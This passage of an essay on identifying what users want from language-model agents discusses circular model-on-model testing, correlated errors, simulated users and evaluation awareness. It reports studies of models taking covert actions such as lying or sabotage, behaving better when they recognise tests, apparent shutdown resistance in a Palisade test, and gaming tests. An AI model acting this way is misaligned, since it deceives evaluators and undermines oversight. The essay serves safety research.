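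One reply to him is that people do discuss these ideas, so a model can learn them. A model can also build an answer to a new situation from familiar parts. The norms study supports this. It crossed every behaviour with every situation, which produced cases that few people can have written about, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift, and GPT-4.5 still did very well over the whole set.

The model made some large errors. For example, it rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. Survey averages revealed this error, but no such averages exist for the situations agents face. The study also tested only new combinations of familiar parts, whereas an agent can make the parts themselves unfamiliar. Opening a colleague's document to check a date is normal office behaviour, but offices have no custom for an agent that opens 40,000 documents to check one date.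 The agent's user may not have a settled view either. If so, she has no preference for the prior to capture, and she may need to see a concrete scenario before she can form one.

### What the prior leaves to test

Pretrained knowledge therefore reduces how much has to be identified, but some identification is still necessary. *Masked IRL* (2025) learns rewards from demonstrations and instructions. A language model uses common sense to mark which parts of the situation are irrelevant to the instruction, and the learner trains a reward that ignores them. The demonstrations are still needed to determine how the person weighs the remaining parts. A designer working with language-model agents could similarly drop hypotheses that almost nobody holds and skip identification when a request is clear.

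Whether to test a request can then depend on how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do. Suppose a question takes the user one minute to answer and a wrong guess wastes a working day, or 480 minutes. If the model is right 95% of the time, acting without asking wastes 24 minutes on average, so the question is worth asking. If it is right 99.9% of the time, the expected loss is about half a minute, so the question isn't worth the user's time.

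The calculation fails if the model's stated confidence is 99.9% but it is right only 97% of the time, because the real expected loss is then over 14 minutes. A designer can check for this by recording the model's guess and confidence before each human answer, then comparing them with the answers. The designer has to do this separately for different groups of users and for unfamiliar kinds of task, since a good overall average could hide poor guesses about either. Some requests will remain ambiguous even when the probabilities are accurate. "Make the tests pass" is one, because both of its readings are common among programmers.

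## Whether language models can settle what language models should pursue

Some requests still need testing even with a good prior, and in the earlier sections language models also do much of that testing. A language model can propose the reward hypotheses, write the scenarios, predict what each hypothesis recommends, play the user and judge what the agent does. The circularity objection is that if models fill all five roles, one language model's predictions of what people want determine what another learns to pursue.

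It can be stated exactly. Let $\theta$ be what a particular person wants, $M$ everything the models know about her (including anything she has told them), and $D$ the conclusion they reach. If nobody consults her along the way, she can affect $D$ only through $M$. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

$$I(\theta; D) \le I(\theta; M)$$

where $I$ measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. The models cannot finish with more information about her than they had at the start. Their work may still be useful, because going through concrete cases can bring out knowledge that a model has but would not otherwise have used. But if the fact they need about her is missing from $M$, more discussion among models will not supply it.

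### What an error does in each role

A model that proposes hypotheses may leave out the true one. The evidence then favours whichever wrong hypothesis fits best, as with the manager who wanted to avoid promises but seemed to want short replies.

A scenario can test something other than what its writer intended. Gerson and Aditya describe a test by Palisade Research in which models appeared to resist being shut down. The instructions did not specify whether finishing the task or accepting the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared when the instructions made this clear.

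Errors in predicting actions are harder to notice, because they can reverse the meaning of a human answer. In the calendar example, suppose the predictor predicts that a programmer who wants correct code would treat the tests as the definition of "correct" and change the function to satisfy the wrong test, and that only someone indifferent to correctness would leave the function alone. The real programmer wants correct code, so she leaves the function alone and reports the test. If the learner uses these predictions to weight each answer 9 to 1, three such answers count 729 to 1 against what she wants, even though she answered sincerely each time.

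When a language model plays the user, its answers reflect the model's assumptions about her. Suppose she wants her old newsletters deleted, but the simulated user answers "archive" ten times in a row. If each answer is counted as favoring archiving 9 to 1, the odds rise from even to about 3.5 billion to 1, although none of the answers is evidence about what she wants.

A judge's errors go directly into training. If the judge wrongly rewards one-line replies that agree to a deadline, the agent learns to write them, even if every earlier step went well.

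### When nobody proposes the true intent

The objection is most serious when the list contains a proxy for the true intent but not the intent itself. The manager's list had "she prefers short replies" and "she prefers formal replies". A program that selects for disagreement between these two will pair short, informal drafts with long, formal ones. To separate brevity from the true intent, avoiding promises, it would need to pair a short reply that agrees to a deadline with a long one that commits to nothing. Such a pair might turn up by accident, but the program does not select for it. Training on the selected scenarios may then leave the proxy and the true intent tied, which is the situation the ambiguity lemma covers.

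Asking more models does not help if they overlook promises for the same reason. Five models might all accept a list of possible intents as complete. If they would be equally likely to accept it whether or not it included the true intent, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no evidence about whether the true intent is on the list.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Overlap between models' errors is easiest to measure on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

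Using a model from a different company removes little of this overlap in errors. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so choosing the most accurate helpers may increase the overlap.

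These figures depend partly on the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for wrong options that almost any model tends to choose. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, but traced some of the agreement on wrong answers to faults in the test.

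In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some confident errors. It warns that agreement between model families is not itself evidence of correctness. That seems too strong for ordinary questions. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right 94% of the time. If they were both wrong on 20% of the questions, and chose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, an agreed answer would still be right 83% of the time. Agreement is informative here because the right answer is always one of the options, whereas a list of reward hypotheses may not include the intended reward.

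Shared errors also affect judging. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This is the closest evidence on whether models find faults in models of the same family, and it suggests that they miss some of the faults they share.

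Favouritism is a separate problem that may be shrinking. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. The bias was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. However, the test measures only the effect of the label, and a judge with no bias towards its own family can still approve a mistake that it would have made itself.

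### How closely simulated users match real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in a customer-service benchmark with 451 real people across 165 airline and retail tasks. They also ran the same tasks with 31 simulators and scored each from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, its ratings and the agent's results matched those seen with real people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

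The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, partly because simulators were easier to work with. The table compares GPT-4o with the human participants, as percentages of their messages.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 1.0 | 29.0 |
| Polite wording | 49.0 | 15.3 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Changes of strategy | 19.1 | 8.4 |

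Simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at the start. This could hide an agent's failure to ask about unstated preferences, the failure that matters most for reward identification. A simulated user who values privacy may say so in her first message, while a real user may not mention it because she assumes everyone shares the preference. The agent would then appear good at finding out preferences without having had to ask.

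More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and better prompting did not easily fix the problem. When Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into a prompt for GPT-5-mini, some of its behaviour became more humanlike, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that results also depend on which model plays the user. The same agent's success rate on retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. People then played the customer on 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of both gaps, because only five simulated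 runs per task determined which tasks counted as hard.

Simulated and human results differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A designer could therefore be wrong about one group of users even if the simulator works tolerably for another.

Both studies gave the participants and the simulators a goal to act out, so they measured how well a model imitates someone whose goal it has been given. To answer a distinguishing scenario on a real person's behalf, a model would need that person's goal, which is what the scenario is meant to identify.

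### What the objection leaves standing

The objection doesn't apply when a language model writes a scenario and a person answers it. The learner updates on her answer, and that calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the scenario. A model that represents people poorly may write uninformative scenarios and waste her time, but the learner will still update correctly on her answers if the hypotheses and predicted answers are sound. In OPEN, for example, GPT-4 worded the questions and people answered them.

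Proposals are also easier to check than judgements. A person can read "she wants to avoid promises" in a few seconds and say whether it sounds right, and the learner can test it against choices she has already made. If a proposal is wrong, the learner wastes only a few questions. By contrast, someone checking a judge's verdict on a 200-file software change may have to review the change herself.

The helper also doesn't have to be the model in training. A designer can use an older model, a model from another company or several at once, and keep them fixed while the agent learns. An agent that has picked up a bad goal then cannot steer the tests towards situations where it looks good. The evidence on correlated errors limits this benefit, since a different model may have the same gaps, but it is still safer than a helper that also has a bad goal to hide.

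Designers can address the missing hypothesis by including scenarios that no model selected, either drawn at random from real work or written by people. In a harder version of the manager's case, the shorter draft promises less in nine pairs out of ten. Each random pair then has a 10% chance of separating brevity from promising less, so 20 random pairs have an 88% chance of including at least one that does. If only one pair in 100 separated them, the chance would fall to 18%.

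Including such a pair is easier than noticing what it means. If the manager acts on her dislike of promises nine times in ten, she will pick the shorter draft in 82% of random pairs. Someone who really wanted short replies, and was equally reliable, would pick it in 90%. It takes about 100 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Once somebody suspects that promises matter, two consistent answers to well-designed pairs favor one explanation over the other by 81 to 1. Revealing that a hypothesis is missing therefore takes many more human answers than choosing between hypotheses already on the list.

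### Agents that recognise a test

A person's answers can identify the reward, but a designer still has to check what the trained agent pursues. Designers usually test this in artificial scenarios, but agents increasingly recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, trained models not to take covert actions such as lying or sabotage. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the share of samples in which o3 mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% after the training. In further experiments, o3 took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being evaluated, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

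Training that aims only to improve capabilities can also make a model more aware that it is being evaluated. The researchers compared early and late versions of a model from one such run, an experimental reinforcement-learning run at OpenAI. The share of samples that explicitly mentioned evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

Newer models are better at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each closed-source company's newest model had that company's highest. The models may partly have judged writing style, because which model wrote the real transcripts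 explained about 11% of the variation in the scores.

Models often give no sign in their output that they have recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign that it had noticed a test. The internal signal may reflect what benchmark questions look like more than a belief about being tested, but the lack of any sign in the output is clearly weak evidence that a model has noticed nothing. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of Anthropic's report, internal signs suggested that Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

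Noticing a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which statements about being tested had little effect on behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. Anthropic reports only modest behavioural effects in Claude Opus 4.8. However, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous mentions of a test with more refusals and inflated safety scores. How often models mention a test also depends on the scenarios. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few mentions in its scenarios, although it had access to only part of the models' reasoning.

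An agent's good behaviour in a test it recognises is weak evidence of the goal it pursues elsewhere, because many goals lead to the same behaviour in tests. Suppose one agent's goal is to serve the user, and it behaves well 95% of the time everywhere. Another agent's goal is to pass tests, and it behaves well 95% of the time in tests it recognises and 20% of the time otherwise. If the second agent never recognises a test, each good result favours the first by 4.75 to 1, and three good results favour it by more than 100 to 1. If the second agent recognises nine tests in ten, each good result favours the first by only about 1.09 to 1, and it takes 56 good results to reach 100 to 1.

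Even 56 may be too few if the tests resemble one another, because an agent that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. Anthropic withheld some of its results on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the tests were many similar variants of three extreme scenarios, the model had often said it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it was aware of this throughout (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model's alignment for a similar reason.

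Bad behaviour is also ambiguous when an agent recognises that it is being tested, since it may have concluded that nothing it does in a simulation can cause harm. The best way to address this is to observe the agent doing real work, with permissions narrow enough that a mistake does little damage. A designer could also ask models which scenarios look artificial and discard those. But this assumes that the models answer honestly, which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues say nobody has tested.

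### Where human evidence has to enter

Using one model's output to improve another is ordinary bootstrapping and does no harm as long as something outside the models can show that the output is wrong. For code, running the program can do this. For what a person wants, the check has to be evidence from people, who need to supply it at four points. The amounts of evidence below are rough estimates for one kind of task and one group of users, assuming that people answer correctly nine times in ten.

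| What people do | What it checks | Rough amount |
|---|---|---|
| The user answers distinguishing scenarios | Which listed hypothesis is true | At least 8 answers on average, for 20 equally likely hypotheses |
| Other people act out a stated hypothesis | Whether the predicted actions are right | 3 people per hypothesis in each scenario |
| Users choose in scenarios that no model selected | Whether a hypothesis is missing | About 100 answers |
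| People review results that a model has judged | Whether the judge is reliable | 59 reviews |

The first number is the counting bound from earlier, so real questions would take longer. In the second row, if each person follows the stated goal 90% of the time, the majority of three will be right 97% of the time, which is enough to catch a reversed prediction like the one about the programmer. The third row is the manager's calculation. A designer can spread those 100 answers over many users, but this would reveal only gaps that affect many of them. The last row assumes that people agree with the judge in all 59 cases, which would show with 95% confidence that the judge's error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 cases without a disagreement.

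Only the first row has to be repeated for every user. With ten scenarios and two hypotheses in each, the other three rows require about 160 choices and 59 reviews. At a minute per choice and ten minutes per review, that is about 12 and a half hours of human time. A company could manage this, but it is far too much for one user, and the work would have to be repeated for every group or kind of task that needs its own check. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend broad testing with simulators and a smaller set of tasks for people, covering every domain and including both easy and hard cases. They add that agreement among several simulators cannot replace testing with people when the claim is about real users.

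Human evidence also helps only where people can see what matters. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check in Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged 70.6% successful. Some of those agents had probably found another acceptable solution, but others may have left a wrong entry in a database that the customer never saw. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions about sunshine from weather reports that list only temperature, rain and wind. A developer, human or AI, who has only those reports cannot check the answers. A reviewer of an agent's work would need to see the changed database records as well as the conversation.
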